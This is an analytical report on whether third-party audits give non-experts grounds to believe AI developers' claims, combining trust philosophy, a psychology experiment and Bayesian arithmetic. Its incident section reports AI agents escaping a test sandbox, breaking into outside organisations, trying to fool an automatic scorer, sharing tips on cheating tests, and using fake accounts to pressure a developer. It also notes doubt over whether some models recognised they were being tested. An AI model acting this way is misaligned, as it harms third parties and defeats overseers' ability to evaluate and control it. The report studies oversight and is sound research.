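# Third-party audits as grounds for trusting AI developers' claims

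## AI developers' claims and the outside checks on them

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a structured check of the developer's claims and practices by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer and has no stake in the result. The developers discussed here build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They publish a great deal about their own products, including test scores, risk assessments, privacy terms and explanations of what went wrong, but hardly any of their users can check whether it is true. In the older field of financial auditing, accountants examine a company's books for people who cannot do so themselves. The hope behind AI auditing is that outsiders with the right skills and access can do something similar for AI developers' claims.

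Learning that an outside body examined a claim and found it sound may or may not give someone with no technical training good grounds to believe it. That question is harder than whether audits make people feel more trusting, and separate from it, since a worthless audit may reassure people and a careful one may leave them as suspicious as before.

### Four kinds of claim

Here, a claim is a statement by a developer about its system or its own conduct that could turn out to be false. "We take safety seriously" is so vague that it barely qualifies. Claims fall into four kinds, which call for different evidence.

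Some claims concern what a model can do. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI has said its model Astra can "develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Other claims concern how safe a model is, which depends on what it will do once people are using it. In a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage". It judged the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour to be very low but not negligible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety reports, examined that conclusion and agreed with it. However, METR found several of the supporting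 claims weak without further analysis, and it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public.

A third kind of claim concerns users' data. OpenAI stated in a technical report that a security incident in July 2026 had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data". More commonly, companies make promises about how long they keep conversations and whether they train new models on them.

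The last kind of claim concerns the company's own conduct. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in September 2026 that legal advisers at OpenAI had resisted a wider internal inquiry into its agents. The article also quoted a spokesperson's denial: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

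Users can partly check claims about a released model's abilities on their own by giving it a task and seeing whether it succeeds. But a failure shows little, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing time. Success can also be hard to judge, since few people could tell a working exploit from one that only looks plausible.

For the other kinds of claim, most of the evidence is inside the company. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that "the public sees only what the companies choose to disclose." Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verifiers, so this is advocacy, but it is hard to dispute for data handling, because users can't tell from their screens whether the company has deleted a conversation or quietly kept it.

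Safety is also hard to check because the worst behaviour can be very rare. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the open internet. It found six, or about one in 23,500, in which the model had gone on to break into the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Someone who read a thousand of those runs, chosen at random, would have had roughly a 96 per cent chance of missing all six.

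Professionals struggle with the volume too. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts, or records of what a model did and how it reasoned. The transcripts were so long that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also used about $400,000 worth of credit for running OpenAI's models, so no ordinary user is going to repeat the investigation.

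### The vocabulary of checking

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a safety claim. If the developer's own biologists test the model, that is a first-party check. If a drug company tests it before buying access, that is a second-party check, which a customer makes for its own purposes and has no duty to publish. A third-party check comes from a body that is neither the developer nor a customer and has no stake in the result.

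Anthropic describes Irregular, a firm that builds hacking exercises for AI models, as one of its "third-party evaluation partners". That description may be fair when the question is how well Claude can hack. But Irregular has an obvious stake in any account of how Claude came to attack real companies from inside the firm's exercises.

Four more words describe what the checker does, and people often use them interchangeably. Evaluation means measuring what a system does or how an organisation works. It doesn't require anyone to have made a claim beforehand. To evaluate the model in the example, a tester would ask it questions about laboratory procedure and score the answers. The score alone is not enough to determine whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

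Verification means checking whether a developer's claim is accurate. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to do this. A checker can rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, which sometimes reveals errors in the original work. A checker can also examine whether the tests measure the right thing, since a model may do well on questions about pathogens because of its general knowledge of microbiology. Another method is to examine whether the results support the conclusion, since a developer may have treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Devising new tests or trying to break through the model's safeguards goes further, because flaws in the developer's method don't carry over into the check.

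An audit has a wider scope. The auditor compares claims and practices with stated criteria, such as the developer's own published safety policy, and uses non-public information where public information is not enough. An auditor might find the claim about biological weapons accurate and still fault the developer for, say, releasing the model before finishing the tests that the policy requires.

How much outside reviewers see varies a great deal, even between one organisation's reviews of the same company. For their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. In this second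 review, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both documents are titled "Review", so the titles do not show how different the evidence behind them was.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Nobody can currently issue a meaningful certificate for the example claim because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, the field lacks technical standards for testing such capabilities. The certificates AI companies can already obtain cover other things, such as how a company organises its risk management.

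### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models and data. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside.

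According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping on 8 July through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, running code on 41 of its server processes and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. The company concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about the agents, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

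Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR's remit did not include assessing OpenAI's handling of the incident or confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the dates on which the company noticed and reacted come from OpenAI itself.

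In response to the news, Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was probably real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their makers intend.

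Six weeks later the count rose to four. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. By this time it was using stronger language than before. ITPro quotes it as calling the behaviour "more severe" than anything in its earlier published assessments, though not a new kind of misalignment.

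Researchers from an outside group called Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki for programmers, where the agents had been swapping tips on how to cheat in their tests. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

On 18 June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox. The company says it discovered the access in mid-August and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

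So much the companies have admitted. Other points remain allegation or dispute:

- Unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged any investigation, but Nolan notes that its public statement left out what it had known and when. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report of the incident from OpenAI and would not say on what date.
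- Independent researchers attribute activity on at least twelve more websites to OpenAI's agents. The attribution was theirs, and OpenAI had not responded when Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, went to press.
- Australia's prime minister says the model also wrote files to an internal government server. OpenAI's published account does not bear this out, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) described the forensic work as unfinished. Both sides agree that there is no evidence of access to patients' records.
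- In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training explains this or whether the newer models could tell that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

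These cases undermine the assumption that a developer's first account of an incident is complete, though they don't prove that either company knowingly published something false. Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four, and OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face left out the wiki. Freedman and Hadfield had argued in August that the public knew of the hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That was not quite right even then, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in itself, and the wiki soon provided a clearer counterexample. But Nightingale could find only what agents had left on public pages, and outsiders have no way to find a failure that stays on a company's own servers.

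The break-ins at Hugging Face and from Anthropic's exercises happened in tests without the safeguards included in released products, so they are weak evidence about the chatbot a customer uses. Both companies also say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour. That may well be true, but users cannot check this claim either.

The European Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and might open formal investigations.

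### Who does the checking

Few organisations can do this work. Several are research groups, mostly nonprofit: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive or scheme against their users; and Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave. Governments also have institutes, and the UK AI Security Institute is the most prominent in the events of 2026. Commercial auditors include Irregular and the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged to validate its findings about Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield think the large accounting firms also have relevant expertise. Access still depends largely on the developer's consent, though some developers have recently allowed more of it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level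 System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

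## What makes trust in a claim justified

Even when auditors have the same access to Anthropic's systems as an employee, ordinary Claude users see none of what the auditors see. Users have a statement from the company and, at best, one from the auditor. Whether the auditor's statement gives them good reason to believe the company's depends partly on what trust involves.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

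In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Baier distinguished trusting people, which she defined as relying on their good will, from merely relying on them. She imagined a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to scare off poisoners, but they have stopped trusting. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, relied on him without trusting him. If he had slept in one day, they would only have been disappointed, whereas people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, later philosophers often ignored the possibility of being merely let down and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. The distinction matters because a company that miscounts its own incidents lets its readers down without necessarily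 betraying anyone.

Many users of AI products may doubt that the developer cares about them but still use its product because their employer has built their work around it. Third-party audits can give these users some grounds for trusting the developer's claims. A developer that expects outsiders to check its figures has a reason to get them right, even if it doesn't care about its users.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, discuss a related attitude that some philosophers call confidence. A patient may know nothing about the motives of a hospital's staff and still be confident of good care, because laws, certificates and professional norms bind them. On this view, people who cannot know the other side's motives should look for assurances instead of trusting, especially when their interests may conflict. Manzini and colleagues all worked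 at Google, which sells AI assistants, but their argument gives no reason to take Google's word.

In this report, trust in a claim is justified when a person's reasons for relying on it make it likely to be true, regardless of how they feel about the developer. Baier would probably have called this reliance rather than trust.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or company being trusted, and either can exist without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that raising trust is a poor aim in itself, because trust in the untrustworthy does harm. She also rejected Baier's condition that we must presume good will in those we trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that we seem able to trust strangers without presuming this.

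Katherine Hawley (2014) left motives out of her account of trust. She held that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. Being trustworthy, on this account, means acting in line with one's commitments, for whatever reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. That person has made no commitment to feed anyone, so a colleague who counts on the leftovers is relying on the person, not trusting them.

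Hawley's account suits companies fairly well. An auditor has no good way to establish whether a developer means well, but it can check whether the developer kept its promises, such as a promise to finish certain tests before a release. That check is direct evidence of trustworthiness if Hawley is right, but mostly evidence of reliability if Baier is, since a company might keep its promises only because it fears a fine. Hawley's account is harder to apply when commitments are implicit. Critics who fault OpenAI for taking 84 days to notify Australia assume that the company had a commitment to be quicker, and an auditor would have to establish what that commitment was before judging whether OpenAI kept it.

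The Stanford entry also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. A similar distinction applies to claims. In August 2026, a reader who believed Anthropic's count of three incidents had a decent reason, since the company had searched its own records and volunteered damaging information, but the count was wrong. Someone who believes a true claim because they like the company's adverts is right only by luck. Users can judge a claim only by the evidence they have, so what matters for them is whether that evidence is good.

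Believing a claim is also much narrower than trusting the company that makes it. A reader can accept OpenAI's figure for the server processes its agents reached at Hugging Face without thinking OpenAI is especially honest, because the figure is embarrassing and Hugging Face could have contradicted it. A reader might also think a company is honest but disbelieve its safety assessment because they think its staff probably made a mistake.

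### Depending on experts

Hardly anyone can check most of what they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson need not have the expert's evidence, be able to assess it, or even understand it. If rational belief required this, Hardwig argued, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

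Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists had spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper.

Hardwig also claimed that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the proposition itself, because the case for a theory gets no stronger when one more person learns that a physicist has evidence for it. Many philosophers would dispute this, but he was surely right that a chain of people vouching for each other has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

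With an audit, the user has reasons to believe that the auditor has reasons to believe that the developer has good reasons for its claim. Hardwig gives the similar example of a patient who asks local doctors which cardiologist is good. He points out that the patient still depends on experts, and now depends on more of them.

Audits differ in whether the auditors see the evidence behind a developer's claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the underlying evidence. METR's investigators read transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had done, and came to disagree with OpenAI's first account of what the agents were trying to do. The second kind of audit is more useful to a reader who doubts the developer, although the transcripts were still OpenAI's records.

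Hardwig thought that a rational layperson must normally defer to the experts they recognise. But he allowed exceptions where the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He observed that these suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and detect the bias. A developer describing its own product falls under the first exception even if nobody there has done anything wrong. Much of the value of an audit comes from having someone with the right skills and access test the developer's claims as a fellow expert would.

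For Hardwig, the layperson needs good reasons to think that the expert knows the subject. Philosophers disagree about whether listeners always need independent reasons like these before believing a speaker. David Hume held that we are entitled to believe testimony only because we have observed that witnesses are usually right. Philosophers in his tradition, known as reductionists, want support such as a track record or corroboration. Thomas Reid held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and his followers conclude that we may believe a speaker unless we have a reason not to. In Reid's favour, small children learn almost everything from adults whose reliability they have never tested. Critics usually reply that a default right to believe seems to license gullibility, at least in adults, who can watch for signs that a speaker is careless or insincere.

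The dispute between followers of Reid and Hume matters less once people have a reason to distrust a developer, because the default right to believe a speaker then lapses. The incidents of 2026 gave many people such a reason, and in that situation both sides want independent support for the developer's claims. They still disagree about the auditor. A follower of Reid could accept METR's findings until something counts against METR, while a follower of Hume would first ask how its earlier findings held up. Users have some reason to side with Hume here, since most auditors need the developer's consent to get access.

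### What public doubt does to a listener's reasons

In epistemology, a defeater is a reason that weakens or removes the justification for a belief. John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the person who painted it says it is white, you have a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief is false. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer much reason to think so.

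The discovery of a fourth incident showed that Anthropic's count of three was wrong. The German wiki affair gave the public less reason to trust OpenAI's statement that the July incident had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data", although nobody has produced evidence that the statement is false. Programmers' tips on a wiki have nothing to do with customer records, but the public now knows that OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face left out another embarrassing episode. How much less the public should trust the statement depends on how much more likely OpenAI would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

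To answer a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think a claim is false, a developer needs evidence about the disputed matter itself. An undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the developer's word supports the claim, can leave listeners roughly where they would be if the developer had said nothing. They must then either regain a reason to take its word, which is likely to take years, or find support that does not depend on its word, such as an audit. If a security firm examines the logs of the systems that hold OpenAI's customer data and finds no sign of intrusion, a user can believe that no intrusion occurred without first deciding whether OpenAI is candid.

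However, if OpenAI chose which logs the firm saw, anyone who doubts OpenAI's candour should also doubt the selection. An audit also helps only with the claims it covers. OpenAI's account of when it noticed the attack was outside METR's remit, so METR's visit gave sceptics no new reason to believe it.

### Doubts about competence and doubts about integrity

A developer's claims can be unreliable because its staff make mistakes or because they mislead people. Anthropic's failure to search one set of transcripts looks like a mistake. Unnamed sources allege that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet, which would be a failure of integrity.

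*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments on how people react to doubts about someone's competence and doubts about their integrity. In the first, 200 students watched a job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter told her that, according to references from her last employer, she had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

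In the second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board. It announced that "a thorough independent audit of her client files" had found evidence of malfeasance, or else that it had found none. The students rated the accountant's integrity from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| Accusation | Her response | No ruling | Audit found her guilty | Audit cleared her |
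|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

Without a ruling, an apology worked better for ignorance and a denial worked better for dishonesty. Fuoli and co-authors report that later experiments have found the same pattern. Kim and colleagues attribute it to differences in what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence. But people tend to think that only dishonest people act dishonestly, so they treat one dishonest act as decisive evidence of dishonesty. One honest act does little to change that judgment, because dishonest people also behave well when watched.

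Guilty accountants who falsely denied acting on purpose were rated no lower for integrity than those who admitted it. Kim and colleagues worry that this rewards lying. In their own data, however, students were less willing to hire the accountant after a false denial (2.82 on a seven-point scale) than after a true confession (4.07).

In a pilot study with 71 students, ratings of an accountant's integrity averaged 5.11 before an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing and 2.14 straight after it. In the main experiment, an accountant who denied the charge and was then cleared by an audit scored 5.30. The comparison is rough because the students were different, but a favourable audit seems to have repaired the damage completely. In the first experiment, neither an apology nor a denial had generally done so.

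This does not show that the students were right to be reassured, because they had no way to find out how anyone had examined the files. The researchers had invented the audit and printed the ruling on official-looking letterhead. A worthless audit on the same letterhead would presumably have reassured the students just as well. The lesson about dishonesty also applies less well to companies than to individuals. Different people may write a developer's privacy terms, technical reports and press statements, so one misleading press statement does not by itself discredit everything else the developer publishes. It is stronger evidence against the other documents if the same executives approve all of them.

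An auditor can settle doubts about a developer's competence more easily than doubts about its honesty. The auditor can rerun a test or recount some incidents, and a developer that has made an honest mistake has little reason to obstruct these checks. If the developer may be dishonest, the auditor also has to consider whether it has seen the right records.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out deception serious enough to affect its conclusions. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such audits, so they had little reason to understate what the audits can do. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic came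 nine months later and may belong higher on the scale. Still, the audits of early 2026 could reassure someone who suspected a developer of carelessness far more than someone who suspected it of lying.

### The argument from audit

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust in an AI model "warranted" if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how trustworthy the model is could change how much the user trusts it. If a user trusts a model because of its polished interface, that trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. Rich developers can afford both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model as much as before.

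Users who cannot follow a model's reasoning have to rely on evaluations of its behaviour, which experts may carry out for them. Ideally, a model would pass an evaluation only if it would also do what the user expects of it. Jacovi and colleagues call this expected behaviour a contract and insist on stating it explicitly.

The same test works for audited claims. If the claim had been false, would the user have found out? The falsehood would have to show up in the check, the auditor would have to report it, and the news would have to reach the user intact. Spelled out, this gives an argument with six premises:

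1. The claim is definite enough to check.
2. The check would probably have come out differently if the claim were false.
3. The auditor is free and willing to report what it finds.
4. The public report conveys the finding without distortion.
5. What the auditor examined is what the user relies on.
6. The user has reasons to believe premises 2 to 5.

If all six premises hold and the auditor reports that the claim passed the audit, the user has good grounds to believe it, though not proof. Premise 2 is qualified by "probably", and a claim that was very implausible beforehand may remain doubtful even after a good audit.

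The first premise rules out slogans and also some claims that sound definite, such as "No impact on customer data." To check that claim, an auditor would need to know whether an agent's access to customer records counts as an impact if the agent never read them. If the developer decides this only after seeing the results, it can choose a meaning that makes the claim true.

The second premise is the most demanding because it covers the auditor's skill and access as well as the method. A quiz on laboratory procedure does not satisfy it if a model would score about the same whether or not it could help someone build a weapon. If the developer is dishonest, a check that would catch its errors might still miss what it has hidden.

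Premises 3 and 4 can fail even when the audit work is excellent. A contract might let the developer block publication, or an auditor might soften its conclusions in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public will often get a summarised or redacted report, while the company's board and perhaps a regulator receive the full one. That may be unavoidable for security secrets, but readers then can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed their minds. Readers can also be misled when nothing is deleted. For example, a hurried reader could easily take the true statement "METR investigated the incident" to mean that METR had confirmed OpenAI's timeline.

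The fifth premise can fail because a company may change a product soon after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold. The system studied can also differ from the released product from the start, as it would in any study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which ran without a released product's safeguards.

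The sixth premise may be too strong for users who have heard nothing against the developer. Trust can be warranted in the sense used by Jacovi and colleagues even if the user has no idea how the evaluation works, and externalist philosophers hold that a reliable connection between a belief and the truth is enough to justify it. But a person who has read about the incidents already has a reason to doubt the company's word, and a sound audit does not resolve that doubt unless the person has reason to think the audit is sound.

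The reasons for believing premise 2 may themselves be technical, in which case the user needs another expert to vouch for the auditor, and then another to vouch for that expert. Hardwig would accept this dependence. The user does not have to understand the tests, because some of the reasons can be about the auditor, such as whether it has published findings that a developer would have preferred to keep quiet, as METR has done more than once. It is unclear how well a non-expert can judge an auditor from such signs.

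The premises also have to all be true. Someone who thinks each of premises 2 to 5 has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should think there is about a 66 per cent chance that all four are true.

### Honest developers, dishonest developers

None of the six premises is about the developer's honesty or good will, and the conclusion is only that one claim is likely to be true.

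Suppose an honest developer states that it deletes conversations after thirty days, and it does. It hires a firm that reads the privacy policy, interviews a manager and issues a favourable report. A user who believes the claim because of this report believes something true about a company that deserves trust. But the firm would have written the same report if the developer had lied and kept the conversations for years, and the user would have believed the lie. Premise 2 therefore fails, and the report gives the user no good reason for the belief. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) classifies such trust as appropriate but not warranted. The user may still have other grounds for the belief, such as the developer's record.

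Suppose a developer with a history of concealing incidents truthfully claims that it deletes conversations within thirty days. An auditor creates test accounts without telling the developer which they are, waits thirty days, and searches the live systems and backups with its own tools. It finds nothing and publishes its methods in full. A user who knows this has good grounds to believe the claim, even though the developer's own word is weak evidence. The audit gives the user no new grounds to believe the developer's next statement about an incident, or to assume that it will still delete conversations next year.

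A run of such audits could show that the developer had become honest, but only slowly, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, dishonest people behave well when someone is watching. Claims that the developer made before it expected anyone to check them would be better evidence of its character.

The developer's character matters only for premise 2. An honest developer would tell the auditor about a forgotten backup, but a dishonest one might keep a second copy on a system the auditor doesn't know exists. So a search that is good enough for an honest developer could be inadequate for a dishonest one.

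## How much a favourable audit should change a doubter's mind

Someone who doubts a claim and then learns that an auditor has passed it has to weigh the doubt against the report. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the method, and it is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 20 per cent chance of being true has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. On seeing a favourable report, the doubter should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a favourable report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

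new odds = old odds × P(favourable report if true) ÷ P(favourable report if false)

If a favourable report is equally likely whether the developer's claim is true or false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the report should change nobody's mind. The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called such evidence neutral.

### A sound audit and a lax one

Suppose a doubter gives a probability of 0.2 to the earlier claim that a developer deletes conversations within thirty days. A sound audit, with secret test accounts and a search of the backups, passes 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. It may fail a true claim if, for example, the auditor mistakes a harmless log for a stored conversation. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so a favourable report raises the odds from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of about 0.82.

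If the auditor only reads the privacy policy and interviews a manager, it might pass 80 per cent of false claims. The ratio is then 1.125, and the doubter's belief should rise only to about 0.22, even though the two reports could have the same wording.

The doubter should care much more about how often false claims pass than about how often true ones do. If the sound audit passed only 60 per cent of true claims, a favourable report would still raise belief to 0.75. If it instead passed 35 per cent of false claims, belief would reach only 0.39. A strict auditor that fails many deserving developers is a nuisance to them, but its approval is still good evidence because it rarely passes false claims.

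The reader's initial belief matters too. After the same sound audit, someone who first gave the claim a probability of 0.05 should end at about 0.49, and someone who first gave it 0.5 should end at about 0.95. They can still disagree about the claim even if both read the report correctly.

These percentages are invented. Outsiders rarely learn which audited claims were false, so they can't look up how often false ones pass. When an audit consists of tests, the number of tests also limits how low that rate can be. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing audits, because it shows which weaknesses most reduce an audit's value as evidence.

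Bayes' rule needs a claim that is definitely true or false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She thinks outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence about that risk. A doubter could still apply Bayes' rule to such evidence, but would first have to choose a more precise claim, such as that a particular monitor catches agents that try to switch it off.

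### An auditor that might approve anything

So far the auditor has reported whatever it found. Now suppose there is a chance, c, that it would report favourably regardless, perhaps because it is afraid of losing access or wants to be hired again. Otherwise it does its usual work, passing a fraction a of true claims and a fraction b of false ones. Then:

P(favourable report if true) = c + (1 − c)a

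P(favourable report if false) = c + (1 − c)b

The top line is a probability, so it can't be more than 1, and the bottom line can't be less than c because b can't be negative. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/c, however good the audit methods are, and it reaches 1/c only if the auditor's own work is perfect.

For the sound audit and the doubter who starts at 0.2, the results are:

| Chance c of automatic approval | Likelihood ratio | Ceiling, 1/c | Doubter's new belief |
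|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | none | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 9.3 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.31 |

When c is 0.2, a favourable audit should leave the doubter thinking the claim is about as likely to be false as true (a probability of 0.49). Eliminating the auditor's technical mistakes would raise this only to 0.56, whereas eliminating the chance of automatic approval would raise it to 0.82. Reaching 0.95 would require a ratio of 76, which is impossible unless c is below about 1.3 per cent.

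The limit on how much a favourable audit should change a doubter's mind depends specifically on the chance of automatic approval when the developer's claim is false. That chance is probably higher than the average over all claims, because a developer with something to hide has more reason to pressure its auditor.

Unfavourable reports don't have this problem. An auditor that approves everything never writes one, so c drops out of the calculation. An unfavourable report from the sound audit has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11, and should lower the doubter's belief from 0.2 to about 0.03 whatever the value of c. (An auditor with a grudge against the developer would create the opposite problem.)

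An unfavourable report is also evidence about the auditor. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). This verdict shows that METR does not approve everything. It should only slightly reduce a doubter's worry that METR sometimes gives way, because an auditor might stand firm on the quality of an argument but yield when more is at stake.

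Cotra suggests that auditors can also bring c down by publishing their evidence and explaining how they analysed it, so that outside scientists can spot the overly friendly ones. She admits that METR fell short of this in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where it described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the auditor is not lying. And non-experts gain from published evidence only if some expert reads it and complains when it is poor.

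### Choosing which audits to publish

Even if auditors are honest, the public can be misled when the developer decides which of their reports to release. If a middling audit passes 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, its likelihood ratio is 3, so one favourable report should raise the doubter's belief in a claim from 0.2 to 0.43.

Suppose the developer can commission three such audits, independent of each other, and publish one favourable result. If the claim is false, the chance that all three auditors fail it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the developer has a 65.7 per cent chance of getting a favourable result to publish. If the claim is true, the chance is 99.9 per cent. The ratio falls to 0.999 ÷ 0.657, or about 1.5, and the doubter should end with a probability of 0.28 that the claim is true. With ten audits the ratio would be about 1.03, and the published report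 should barely change the doubter's mind.

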